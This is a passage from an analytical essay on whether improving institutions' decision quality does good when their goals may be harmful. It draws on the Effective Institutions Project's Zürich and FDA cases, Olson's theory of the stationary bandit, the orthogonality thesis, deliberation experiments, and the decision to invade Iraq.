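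If some knowledge of biotechnology has *g* = 2 and *h* = 8, the threshold is 0.8, so teaching it to an actor does net good only if the actor devotes more than four-fifths of its effort to good ends. If a piece of global priorities research has *g* = 9 and *h* = 1, the threshold is only 0.1. A government that divides its effort equally between good and bad ends would do 3 units of net harm with the biotechnology knowledge and 4 units of net good with the research.

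Vaintrob's formula cannot show this difference because it puts every ability on a single scale of decision quality. The break-even point is therefore always an alignment of zero, whatever the institution learns. Under Aird and Shovelain's framework, a reformer who doubts an institution's goals can look for something with a lower threshold to teach it, rather than refuse to help at all.

### How the Effective Institutions Project counts harm

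Neither framework gives a reformer a procedure for deciding whether to work with a particular ministry. The Effective Institutions Project proposed one in 2021. It has a detailed version for people who already have an institution and a plan in mind, and a simpler version for comparing many institutions. Users of the detailed version estimate an opportunity, a risk and a cost, then in effect subtract the risk from the opportunity and divide the result by the cost.

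The opportunity is the good that a reformer's involvement would do. To estimate it, the user asks how much the reform would improve the world if the institution adopted it, how long the effects would last, and how much the reformer's help would raise the chance of success. The user can add indirect effects, such as lessons for similar reforms elsewhere, but the Project advises estimating these conservatively. The cost is only what the reformer spends, including staff time.

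The risk is the chance that a reform makes things worse. A clumsy reformer might spoil a plan that would otherwise have worked, or a failed attempt might crowd out a better one or make other institutions less willing to change. The Project also asks whether a successful reform could leave the world worse off because the institution cares too little about the people it affects indirectly. Its example is an institution that uses its new skill to benefit its own constituents while harming everyone else. For instance, a trade ministry that learned to negotiate better might impose harsher terms on poorer countries.

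This question accounts for both the probability and the size of the harm that could come from improving a harmful institution. It also covers institutions that mean no harm but don't consider outsiders, which are probably far more common than secret police forces. The Project says that techniques for improving decision quality are suitable only for institutions that pass this minimal test.

#### The Zürich aid initiative

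The Project illustrates the detailed version with a ballot initiative in Zürich, which the Effective Altruism Foundation launched in 2016 to increase the city's spending on international aid and direct it to cost-effective programmes. In November 2019, 70 per cent of voters approved a modified version. The new law roughly doubled the aid budget, to about $8 million a year, and requires the city to consider scientific research on effectiveness and cost-effectiveness when it distributes the money. In Vaintrob's terms, the city moved in both directions, because it took on more responsibility for poor people abroad and adopted a better way of choosing how to help them.

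The Project measured the benefit in wellbeing-adjusted life years, which weight years of life by how well they go. It estimated that the law would produce between 700 and 25,000 of these a year, after allowing for the likelihood that the city's grants would do less good than those of the best charities. The Foundation expected the effects to last 25 to 80 years, which is plausible given that the previous law had stood for nearly 50. While raising money for the campaign, the Foundation put the chance of success at 9 per cent, and nobody else was pushing for such a law. The Project also gave some credit for two later Swiss initiatives that copied the idea. It estimated the total opportunity at 40 to 20,000 wellbeing-adjusted life years.

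The estimated risk was small, at 0 to 80 wellbeing-adjusted life years, and came entirely from the possibility that a badly run campaign would discourage campaigns in other cities. The Project noted a possible harm to outsiders, since only Swiss organisations could receive the money, but this restriction would have existed anyway, and the new rules brought the city's interests closer to those of the people it was helping. The campaign cost about $220,000, more than twice the planned $100,000.

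| Use of $100,000 | Range of wellbeing-adjusted life years | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Zürich campaign | 40 to 10,000 | 1,600 |
| Cash transfers to poor households | 180 to 900 | 400 |
| Anti-malaria programmes | 1,500 to 8,500 | 4,000 |

The campaign's median is four times that of cash transfers but less than half that of malaria programmes. Its range is so wide that the campaign could have been worse than cash transfers or better than malaria programmes. The calculation is also hard to follow. Multiplying even the low ends of the published figures (700 a year for 25 years at a 9 per cent chance of success) gives about 1,600, far above the bottom of the published range. The simulation seems to include a further reduction that the written case does not explain.

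The example shows that a reformer can put rough numbers on a change of goals and compare it with ordinary charity. But it is an easy test of the question about harm, because the whole purpose of the reform was to help people outside the institution. A plan to improve forecasting in a defence ministry would have been a much harder test.

#### The US Food and Drug Administration

The other worked example uses the simpler version. It is about giving a better emergency plan to the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that approves medicines and oversees food safety. The Project estimated how much existential risk over the next century depends on the agency's decisions, without assessing a specific plan. It multiplied the probability of each kind of disaster (pandemics, a collapse of the food supply, and all other dangers) by the share of it that the agency might influence. The total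 was at most 0.171 percentage points, nearly all of it from pandemics.

The Project then guessed that deliberate reform could remove 60 per cent of this risk, and that other reformers would achieve half of that anyway. Multiplying 0.171 by 0.6 and by 0.5 gives an upper limit of about 0.05 percentage points for the reduction, but the Project thought 0.0001 to 0.001 points more likely.

This version leaves out the risk that a reform will do harm. The Project argues that this risk depends on the details of a plan, and at this stage there isn't one. It therefore calls the result an upper limit, to be followed by the detailed version. The omission matters little for an agency whose mission is public health, but the same method would give very high scores to some harmful institutions. The score depends on the gap between an institution's best and worst plausible performance, where "best" means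 best for the world, and on how far a well-designed effort could move the institution towards the best. For a powerful and brutal government that gap is vast, so it scores well if reform is at all possible. The score doesn't indicate whether the right reform is better forecasting or a different government.

### Does the ranking select by goals?

The Project used the simpler version for its 2022 ranking of institutions. It started from a list of 1,207 candidates, cut this to 77, and wrote profiles of 41. To help with the selection, it asked experts to name institutions "among the most powerful or influential in the world", and 30 replied. It then estimated how much each institution affects the world, how open it is to change, and how much of the change would happen without outside help. None of these estimates is a score for the institution's goals. When the Project later surveyed experts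 again about the world's most important institutions, the US federal government came top for the second time.

Goals entered the ranking indirectly. The Project assumed, unless it had contrary evidence, that an institution socially distant from effective altruism would be harder to influence. It also thought OpenAI might be relatively open to feedback because of its altruistic origins, and credited the European Union with paying more attention to catastrophic risks than most large governments. Institutions that share the reformers' concerns therefore tend to score higher for openness. But enough power can outweigh this, as the Chinese Politburo's high ranking suggests.

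Because the ranking selects mainly by power and openness to change, it falls outside Vaintrob's definition of targeted improvement. But it would be unfair to call it value-neutral, because the Project does not recommend improving the decisions of every institution on the list. The Project warned readers that it had not counted accidental harm and advised them to learn more about the institutions before trying to change them. In reply to a reader, it said that strengthening an institution's technical abilities through methods such as forecasting might be "premature or unwise" without confidence in the institution's alignment.

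Several of the ideas it proposed for further work were also about what institutions pay attention to. They included a group in the US Congress to speak for future generations, a National Security Council unit for existential risks from new technologies, and better education on AI safety for the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Project has since done more work on AI. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Institutions Project AI Governance Work* describes a two-year grant of $400,000 for research, outreach, fundraising and advice to donors on that subject.

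Ranking institutions by power is a reasonable place to start if changing their goals is an option, because changing the goals of a powerful institution does the most good. It is a dangerous way to choose institutions for someone who can offer only a forecasting course. The article blurs this difference when it describes tools such as forecasting and prediction markets as often having a reliably positive effect wherever institutions adopt them. The question about harm to outsiders was meant to test that assumption.

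### Changing what institutions aim at

The Effective Institutions Project describes goal change as a kind of moral circle expansion, the process by which people come to care about more and more beings. An institution usually serves its voters, customers or members first. On this account, it becomes more altruistic when it also answers in practice to the other people it affects. The Project cautions that a charity defending an oppressed group would not obviously improve by giving equal weight to the oppressors, and that no army will ever care as much about foreigners as about its own citizens. It still thinks even a small expansion at many powerful institutions would do a great deal of good.

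Existing institutions can ignore future generations more easily than any other group, since people who don't yet exist can't vote, sue or buy anything. Reformers have proposed giving them representatives, such as a commissioner who reviews new laws or a committee of legislators. Vaintrob was unsure whether all of these proposals belong in the field. She leaned towards excluding new institutions and including changes to existing ones, such as a parliament setting up a committee on existential risks. A representative changes a government's goals in practice only if the government has to respond. If ministers can ignore a commissioner's reports, the commissioner would change little beyond the government's stated goals.

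Incentives can change how an institution behaves without changing anyone's beliefs. The health insurer described earlier, whose managers earn bonuses for refusing valid claims, would behave better if it paid them for settling claims correctly. Similarly, one commenter on Vaintrob's essay argued that approval voting, which Vaintrob had classed as neutral, brings powerful people's goals closer to the public good by tying politicians' interests more closely to the population's. This argument is persuasive only to the extent that voters want good things.

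Vaintrob cites Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in effective altruism, as arguing for "truth-seeking self-aware altruistic decision-making", and reads this as a way to improve decision quality and alignment together. An aid agency that wants to help but never checks its results may spend years on a useless programme. One that checks carefully but mainly wants to please its donors may get better at raising money without helping more people. Teaching altruism and careful reasoning together guards against both failures, at least among people who accept both, but an institution can still adopt the forecasting exercises without the altruism.

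#### Who decides which goals are better?

One objection to trying to change an institution's goals is that reformers have no right to impose their values on it. Respondents to the Effective Institutions Project's survey raised versions of this objection when they rejected the part of the project's definition about values. Some feared that outsiders would be suspicious, and several wanted reform to follow each institution's own preferences. Others thought the field was stronger in other areas.

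Respondents showed a similar reluctance in the rest of the survey. All of them thought that institutions' governance, leadership and culture were at least somewhat within the field's scope, but only 62 per cent said the same of determining goals and strategies. Strategy accounted for much of that figure, since among those who rated the individual topics, 96 per cent included strategic planning and only 54 per cent included ethics. About nine in ten respondents who gave their background belonged to the effective altruism movement, so the doubts came mostly from people who share the values in question.

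The worry about suspicion is a reason for tact, and perhaps for a different name, but it does not show that goals are unimportant. Outsiders would have more cause for suspicion if reformers hid such aims. A more basic issue with the view that reform should follow an institution's own preferences is that these are usually the preferences of the people who control it, while many of the consequences fall on others. A consultant who helps the secret police on the police's own terms is still taking sides, because the critics the police arrest never agreed to those terms. Moss suggested, in a passage he later withdrew because of a different claim in it, that people are more willing to judge organisations' values than one another's because organisations lack the rights of human beings and can more easily gain disproportionate power.

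The objection is stronger when it concerns who the reformers are. The Project described the people behind its method as largely English-speaking professionals from industrialised countries with representative governments. It acknowledged that some thinkers would reject any single definition of the common good for all communities, because such a definition violates each community's right to determine its own affairs. A small group with such a narrow background could easily mistake its own preferences for general wellbeing.

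Much therefore depends on how reformers try to change goals. In Zürich they made their case publicly, the people who would pay for the new policy voted on it, and a later vote could reverse it. Placing sympathetic officials in a ministry without telling anyone why would have none of these safeguards, even if the officials pursued the same policy. Targeted improvement is less of a problem, since an institution that doesn't get a free forecasting course keeps its goals and its present abilities. Consent is hardest to establish for future generations. Present voters can agree to bear the cost of protecting them, but nobody can ask future people whether their representative speaks for them accurately.

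Reformers who enter an institution may also gradually adopt its values. One commenter on Vaintrob's essay feared that this would happen, while another, with experience of British policy, had seen no sign of it among the hundreds of effective altruists working there. The absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because people whose values have shifted may not notice or report it.

### Methods that favour good aims

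When reformers cannot choose who uses a method or change the users' goals, Vaintrob advises developing asymmetric methods, which are easier to use for the common good than for harm. The idea owes much to the blogger Scott Alexander's 2017 essay "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons". Alexander contrasts reasoned debate with violence and rhetoric. A violent group can win whether or not it is right, but a fair debate gives an advantage to the side with the truth.

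Carl Shulman applied the idea to Aird and Shovelain's framework in a comment on their essay. He pointed out that many resources give people power only for certain purposes. Strict reproducibility standards in science bring prestige to researchers who find real effects, but make it harder for them to use that prestige to promote false results later. Democracy gives politicians power but limits them to actions the public will accept. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has influence over donors but could not persuade most of them to fund a charity that had failed in good trials. Shulman concluded that altruists should give special weight to tools that favour correct views, such as science, debate and betting. The philosopher Stefan Schubert described this as an alternative to empowering people who seem benevolent and wise, because it creates structures that help anyone do good.

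In the earlier model, asymmetric methods have a low threshold. If a method adds 9 units of good when used for good ends and only 1 unit of harm when used for bad ones, it is safe to release as long as its users devote at least a tenth of their effort to good ends. The reformer therefore needs to know much less about who the users are.

Favouring correct views is different from favouring good aims. A betting market rewards accurate predictions about anything, including where a government's critics will meet next week. If the secret police used one, it would favour the officers who predicted correctly and make the police more dangerous. Public debate does better because the critics can take part, which makes a policy that depends on lies about them harder to defend. But an audience may still hear the truth and not care. Of Shulman's examples, democracy and GiveWell come closest to what Vaintrob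 wants, because their influence depends on the continued consent of voters or donors. Shulman offers the examples as illustrations and does not measure how asymmetric they are.

Aird accepted Shulman's point and added two footnotes about it. He thought the framework could already account for it, because a tool that is more useful for good plans by definition gives more intelligence or power to benevolent actors. But he agreed that it is often better to examine the tool than the people who will receive it.

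## Does better reasoning improve an institution's goals?

A secret police force with an alignment of −0.7 and a decision quality of 0.5 does more harm as its decisions improve, provided its goals stay the same. But its goals may change, because officers who learn to question their evidence might also begin to question their orders. If better reasoning generally has this effect, value-neutral improvement would partly offset the harm it does in the worst cases, and reformers would have less reason to choose which institutions to help based on their goals.

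Vaintrob's formula, benefit = *v·q*, shows how strong the effect would have to be. Suppose an institution's alignment rises by *s* for each unit of decision quality it gains. A small improvement in quality then changes its benefit, per unit of quality, by

*v* + *q·s*

The first term is the direct effect of greater skill and the second is the correction. For the police the sum is −0.7 + 0.5*s*, which is positive only if *s* is above 1.4. Even at that steep rate, the force's alignment would reach zero only when its decision quality reached 1. If *s* were 0.5, the sum would be −0.45, so the correction would remove about a third of the added harm. For an institution with good goals, a positive *s* adds to the benefit of greater skill and a negative *s* reduces it.

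### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

Vaintrob's doubt that goals improve by themselves draws on the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals (those an agent pursues for their own sake) as independent axes on a graph. One of its examples is an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

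Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which is close to decision quality. With that definition the thesis is hard to deny. He borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who is indifferent to pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and so prefers agony on a Tuesday to slight pain on a Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be a superb planner. Bostrom gives a similar answer to people who believe in objective moral truths. Perhaps anyone who fully understood those truths would act on them, but an agent could plan extremely well without being able to understand them.

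The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how often each one occurs. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that every combination would be easy to build. A person of almost any height can have almost any weight, yet tall people are heavier on average. Similarly, a ministry can have cruel goals and excellent judgment, although the pairing might be rare. The size of *s* depends on such averages, so the thesis does not determine it.

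Human institutions probably vary less than possible minds do. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster within the space of all possible minds, with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as close neighbours. Most people who work in a ministry care at least a little about fairness and about what others think of them, so learning that a policy hurts children may change what they want, though it would not sway an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand. But an institution's budgets and pay schemes can keep its goals the same even when its staff change their minds.

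Bostrom also offers a reason to expect a low *s*. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it keeps them, so it has a reason to prevent them from changing. A tobacco company with better forecasts would notice a threat to its business earlier and could start lobbying earlier. Bostrom allows for exceptions, including one that fits institutions well. An agent may adopt a new goal, such as keeping its promises, so that others will be willing to deal with it. He adds that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what their values are.

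### The case for moral convergence, and its critics

A more ambitious hope is that people who reason long and well enough will come to agree about what is good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, reports the arguments for this view and finds them weak.

Many people find the case that better reasoning would improve goals persuasive. People with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and autonomy. Many moral disagreements are really about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Prevailing attitudes to slavery, democracy and women have improved over the past few centuries, and most undemocratic governments now at least pretend to be democratic. In future, AI advisers more capable than any human might correct the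 remaining factual and logical errors. In a summary of Forethought's essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill writes that a surprising number of people expect a good chance of a near-best future even if one person ruled the world.

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether convergence would be wide, accurate and motivating, meaning that most people with power would reach the same view, the view would be right, and they would act on it.

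Some writers doubt that better reasoning would lead to wide agreement on goals. People agree now partly because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks satisfying preferences matters will both want a cure for malaria. If technology later let people redesign their lives completely, the first might choose a state of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, and the second would regard that as a loss. Further reflection may therefore turn small differences in values into large disagreements. Some present agreement is also the result of pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the US government campaigned against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

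It is doubtful that people today judge past moral changes accurately, because they learned their values from the world those changes produced and so are likely to approve of them. Past progress also depended on mistreated groups organising and speaking for themselves, which chickens and people who don't yet exist cannot do. Developers might even design digital minds to enjoy their servitude and never complain.

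On motivation, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, then ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. Great wealth also doesn't seem to make people much more generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn in a year.

Their more general argument covers both main views about the nature of ethics. If there is an objective moral truth, it would probably seem alien to most people, who might avoid learning it or learn it and carry on as before. If there is no such truth, people who reflect on their values have no common answer to aim at. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had.

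These arguments are stronger against complete convergence than against a modest improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so on their view people would have to agree very closely. A reformer only needs better reasoning to tend to improve goals. Forethought accepts that rival moral views could agree on the first items of a long list of improvements, such as curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, and few governments have reached the end of that list. A health ministry might well have a positive *s*. The observation about advisers is more damaging at this scale, because an institution that hires forecasters normally wants help with the goals it already has.

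MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in bargaining. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. Neither has to adopt the other's values. A ruler who cares only about himself can benefit his subjects in a similar way, even when they have no power to bargain.

### The selfish ruler who pays for roads

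In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, though he also lived by taking their property. The economist Mancur Olson found this preference puzzling, and his explanation became the basis for a theory of government in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993).

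A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. His victims then have little reason to produce anything. A bandit who settles in one place and keeps the others out can take a regular share instead, and his victims will work and invest because they keep the rest. He gains whenever they become richer, so he has reason to protect them and to provide public goods such as roads. Olson calls this stake in the whole society an "encompassing interest".

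Suppose such a ruler takes one-third of all output and is considering three projects that would each cost him 10. The figures are invented.

| Project | Added output | Ruler's third | Ruler's profit | Left to subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 90 | 30 | +20 | 60 |
| Roads | 45 | 15 | +5 | 30 |
| Schools | 24 | 8 | −2 | 16 |

The ruler pays for policing and roads entirely for his own benefit, and his subjects gain 90 from those two decisions. He refuses to pay for schools, although they would add 24 to output at a cost of 10. Olson's general rule is that a ruler who takes a share *t* of output will fund public goods until the last unit of spending adds only 1/*t* to output. This ruler takes a third, so he needs each unit of spending to add at least 3, and schools add only 2.4.

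Better reasoning helps the subjects when the ruler has been overlooking a profit. If his advisers had wrongly told him that roads would add only 24, he would not have built them, and a correct estimate would change his mind. He would still want only money, but his alignment was already positive, at least on roads, because his income depends on his subjects' output. The bandit who first realises that settling down would be more profitable is a better example of reasoning that improves alignment. He used to want quick plunder from people he would never see again, and now he wants them to prosper.

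The same intelligence can also hurt the subjects. Suppose the ruler has been taking a quarter of an output of 120, which gives him 30 and leaves them 90. A clever adviser calculates that taking a third would make people work less and reduce output to 96, but raise the ruler's income to 32. The subjects would keep only 64, so they would lose 26 while he gained 2. Olson expects a rational autocrat to raise taxes until any further increase would reduce his revenue, and gives the Bourbon kings of France as an example of rulers who took all they could.

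The argument also depends on how long the ruler expects to last. If his profit from the roads would arrive over ten years and he expects to lose power within one, he won't build them. He may do better by seizing any farm or workshop that is worth more than a year of its taxes. Olson writes that a ruler with no reason to care about future output has the incentives of a roving bandit. If a ruler had believed he was secure, an accurate forecast of a coup could lead him to treat his subjects much worse.

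The autocrat has an interest in other people only so far as they affect his income. That interest gives him no reason to spare foreigners, or critics whose arrest doesn't reduce his tax revenue. Olson thinks most of the harm autocrats do to society comes from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, and a ruler may spend the revenue that good roads generate on an invasion. Public goods can also threaten him, since roads and schools help his opponents organise.

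How widely power is shared can matter more than how well the powerful reason. Members of a ruling majority pay for redistribution partly out of their own earnings, so they have a larger stake in total output than an autocrat does. If taxes and earnings together gave them two-thirds of all income, their share of the gain from schools would be 16, and they would build them. By contrast, Olson says a typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity, so it can profit from a policy until the cost to society reaches about a hundred times the lobby's gain. Better reasoning would help the lobby find more such policies.

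Olson supports the theory with historical examples but does not test it statistically. The theory is still a plausible explanation of why some selfish institutions do good, and it implies that reformers should look at how an institution earns its income before offering to improve its judgment.

### A state that needs its people less

The same mechanism can also make an institution's goals worse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes and labour, and that AI able to replace human workers would weaken this dependence. Governments could then serve their citizens less from one budget to the next, even if nobody used AI to seize power, which is a separate danger.

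Suppose that in Olson's model, machines now produce most of the ruler's income, and human work adds only a tenth as much to output as before. Protecting his subjects then raises output by 9 instead of 90. He takes a third of that gain, which is 3, but protection still costs him 10, so he stops paying for it. He would still guard the machines. A ruler who lives off an oil field is in a similar position.

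His alignment has fallen even though his final goal has not changed, so alignment depends on an institution's circumstances as well as on what its leaders want. Better reasoning could make the fall happen sooner, though it is not the cause. A well-run state would notice within a year or two that its clinics no longer paid for themselves, while a badly run one might go on funding them for decades out of habit.

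The strength of this prediction depends on what else leads a government to serve its people. Voters who can remove a government keep some control over it even if it doesn't need their taxes. Officials may also fund clinics because they think sick people should have treatment. But a reformer who relies on Olson's mechanism to keep a state's goals decent is relying on the state's need for its people's work, and that need might not last.

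### Better-run factories

Studies of real institutions seldom measure goals directly. One study of British manufacturers comes close. In principle, better management could lower energy use or raise it, since a well-run factory might waste less energy but also run its machines for longer.

In *Modern Management*, Bloom, Genakos and colleagues (2010) matched scores for management quality with official records of production and energy spending. Interviewers spoke to plant managers by telephone for about 45 minutes and scored 18 practices from one to five, including how the firm tracked performance and set targets. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring them, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firm's finances. The analysis used 1,046 observations of 272 manufacturers from 1999 to 2004.

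Better-managed manufacturers used less energy relative to their output. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of management quality was associated with 17.4 per cent lower energy spending as a share of output and 3.7 per cent higher productivity. The pattern held after adjusting for industry, region, size and other factors, but Bloom and colleagues say it does not prove cause and effect. The management interviews took place after the period the energy figures cover, so the study compares firms with one another and does not follow any firm as its management improves.

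The result is evidence of better means, since a firm that cares only about profit has every reason to save money on energy. The public benefits because saving energy both raises profit and lowers emissions, much as the ruler raises both his own income and his subjects' prosperity when he builds roads. To detect a change of goals, a study would have to look at harm that costs the firm little, such as legal pollution of a river, and see whether better-managed firms avoid it even when doing so reduces profit.

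Efficiency may not reduce total harm either. The better-managed firms spent more on energy in total because they were larger. Whether the country's emissions rise as such firms grow depends on how much of their output replaces that of less efficient competitors.

### A weekend of deliberation

Deliberation is a better test, because participants consider what should happen as well as how to bring it about. In September 2019, an event called America in One Room brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) compared them with 844 people who answered the same questions but did not attend.

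The participants read briefing papers that people with opposing views had checked for balance. They then discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, whose moderators kept their own opinions to themselves. They also questioned panels of experts. They privately rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after this process. Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of the proposals.

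Some opinions changed a great deal. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Republican support for continuing the programme that protects people who entered the country illegally as children rose from 36 to 61 per cent. Democrats moved by as much as 40 points against the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The two parties came significantly closer on 20 of the 26 divisive proposals, while opinions in the control group hardly changed. NORC's *America in One Room*, a page by the research organisation that recruited the participants, reports that Democrats' positive feelings towards Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' towards Democrats by 14.

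It is harder to say whether their goals changed. A Republican who stopped wanting fewer refugees may have come to care more about refugees, or may have learned something about how the government screens them. A rating out of 10 doesn't show which. Fishkin and colleagues note that in similar earlier experiments, people who received only the information changed their opinions little, if at all, which suggests that reading the facts was not enough. But a fact may be more convincing when it comes from someone else in the discussion. The warmer feelings between the parties are the best sign of a change in values, since they concern other people rather than the likely effects of a policy.

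Most of the shift in opinions did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months later, during an election campaign. The participants' views had moved much of the way back, and the remaining effect seemed to disappear when compared with the control group. One large difference remained shortly before the 2020 election, when Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 points in the control group and 28.2 points among the participants. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement, which the weekend seems to have started.

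The experiment gives reformers of institutions some encouragement about people but little evidence about organisations. The participants had no superiors to please and no budget to defend, and could change their minds in private. Legislators usually can't, because party discipline gives them little room to judge an argument on its merits. The event also involved much more than training in reasoning, since it brought opponents together as equals and made each side listen to the other, which a forecasting course doesn't do. And people who agree more are not necessarily closer to the truth. Participants moved left on average in four of the five subjects and right on the economy, so whether their views improved depends on who is judging.

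This and the British study suggest that *s* can be positive in favourable conditions, but they give no reason to expect it to reach 1.4 in a secret police force. For that to happen, officers would have to hear from the people they arrest and be free to act on what they heard.

### Can goals and decision quality be separated?

Decision quality does not depend on whether the goals are good. Some critics reject the question because they think the two cannot be separated. One commenter on Vaintrob's essay argued that bad values lead to bad decisions, so values and decision quality cannot be independent axes on a graph. This is right in the ordinary sense of "good decision", since most people would not call a well-planned massacre one. But another commenter replied that a terrorist organisation could be outstandingly good at producing outstandingly bad outcomes, and as long as such cases are possible,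 goals and decision quality can be separated.

The first commenter also observed that some qualities seem to belong on both axes. Being organised is a good trait, and it improves decisions. Honesty is a stronger example, because a ministry whose staff report their mistakes truthfully will decide better and may also find it harder to lie to the public. More openness inside an institution could also reduce corruption and so bring its conduct closer to its official purpose. These overlaps make *s* larger for some reforms than for others, but the two axes can be correlated and still be distinct.

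The objection is harder to answer when it concerns advisers. Many scientists and officials hold that advisers should supply facts and leave the values to politicians. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, calls this the "neutral advisor ideal" and points out that advisers also help decide which problems deserve attention, propose the options, and simplify the evidence for busy ministers. Values can enter at each step. He also cites the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that accepting a hypothesis means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

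In a hypothetical case, a ministry must decide whether to evacuate a town that may flood. It counts the harm of leaving needlessly as 1 and the harm of staying through a flood as 9. If *p* is the probability of a flood, it should evacuate when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 0.1. A ministry that cared less about the residents might count the harm of staying as 4, which would raise the threshold to 0.2. An adviser who believes the chance is 15 per cent but tells the ministry only that a flood is "unlikely" makes the ministry's moral decision for it, while reporting "15 per cent" leaves that decision to the ministry. Rudner's argument is therefore weaker against probabilities than against verdicts, and training people to give probabilities is one of the main tools of value-neutral improvement.

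Forecasting still requires value judgements, however. Somebody has to decide whether to forecast deaths or damage to property, and whether to include the next valley, which will flood if the town builds a wall. If the ministry has already made these choices, an adviser can follow them and still help it decide better. If it has not, the adviser's own values will shape the forecast. An adviser who includes the next valley because the people there matter has begun to change the ministry's goals. The boundary between value-neutral and value-aligned reform is blurred in practice, but a course in estimating probabilities is still clearly different from a campaign to make the ministry care about its neighbours.

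The word "neutral" can still mislead, because people who hear it may stop checking a reform's effects. One of the best arguments for neutral advisers also applies only to some institutions. Roussos explains that some political theorists want scientists to keep their own values out of policy because voters chose the politicians, not the scientists. That is a good reason for an adviser to defer to an elected government about its goals, but not to a secret police force, whose goals no voter chose.

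## How much harm comes from error and how much from intent?

If better reasoning seldom improves an institution's goals, its effect depends on why institutions do harm. Better reasoning prevents mistakes, but it makes deliberate harm more effective, and it does not restrain an institution that knows about a harm and doesn't care. As a rough test, a harm was an error if the institution would have avoided it had it known the consequences in advance, and was intended or a matter of indifference if the institution would have gone ahead anyway.

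Suppose a share *e* of all institutional harm comes from error. A reform removes a fraction *a* of that harm but adds a fraction *b* to the rest. Total harm then falls only if

*e* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If the reform removes 20 per cent of the harm from error and increases all other harm by 10 per cent, it reduces total harm only when error accounts for more than a third of the total. If the two percentages are equal, error must account for more than half. As in the power-weighted sum, a few very large harms can outweigh many small ones.

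Nobody has measured *e* for the whole world. The cases below are too few to estimate it from, but they show that even famous disasters are hard to classify.

### The invasion of Iraq

People who want to improve institutional decisions often cite the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an error. 80,000 Hours says the war cost trillions of dollars and killed thousands of people, and death counts that include Iraqi civilians are well above 100,000. In 80,000 Hours' account, policymakers misread the phrase "highly probable" and failed to think through what would follow if the estimate was wrong. A commission that President George W. Bush appointed concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. It found no sign that political pressure had altered the judgments, though its mandate did not cover how policymakers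 used them.

Even on this account, a clearer probability would have stopped the invasion only if it had fallen below the level at which the government would attack. If a 50 per cent chance of weapons was enough, it made no difference whether the analysts meant 70 per cent or 99. Some officials may have set the level far lower. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted the government to respond to a 1 per cent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the intelligence failure, argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less confident but would not have reversed their conclusion.

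There is also good evidence for the rival account, in which the decision came first. According to the minutes of a British government meeting in July 2002, eight months before the invasion, the head of the foreign intelligence service reported after recent talks in Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Paul Pillar, who coordinated American intelligence assessments of the Middle East at the time, later wrote that no policymaker in the administration asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no arsenal by the following March. The American government argued that Iraq was hiding its weapons, and invaded without giving the inspectors more time.

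The same decision can be an error for some of the people who made it and a deliberate choice for others. Congress authorised the Iraq war in October 2002, and several members who voted for it later said they would have voted differently if they had known that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. An honest statement of the odds might have changed some of their votes even if it could not have changed the president's mind. A better forecast therefore helps only if it reaches people who are still undecided and have the power to object.

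### Which causes of war are mistakes?

War is a useful test because it destroys things that the two sides could have divided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why governments that understand this still fight. His main answers are the two Qureshi cites, trouble sharing information and trouble making reliable commitments. He also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, but thinks these matter less because one side can usually compensate the other.

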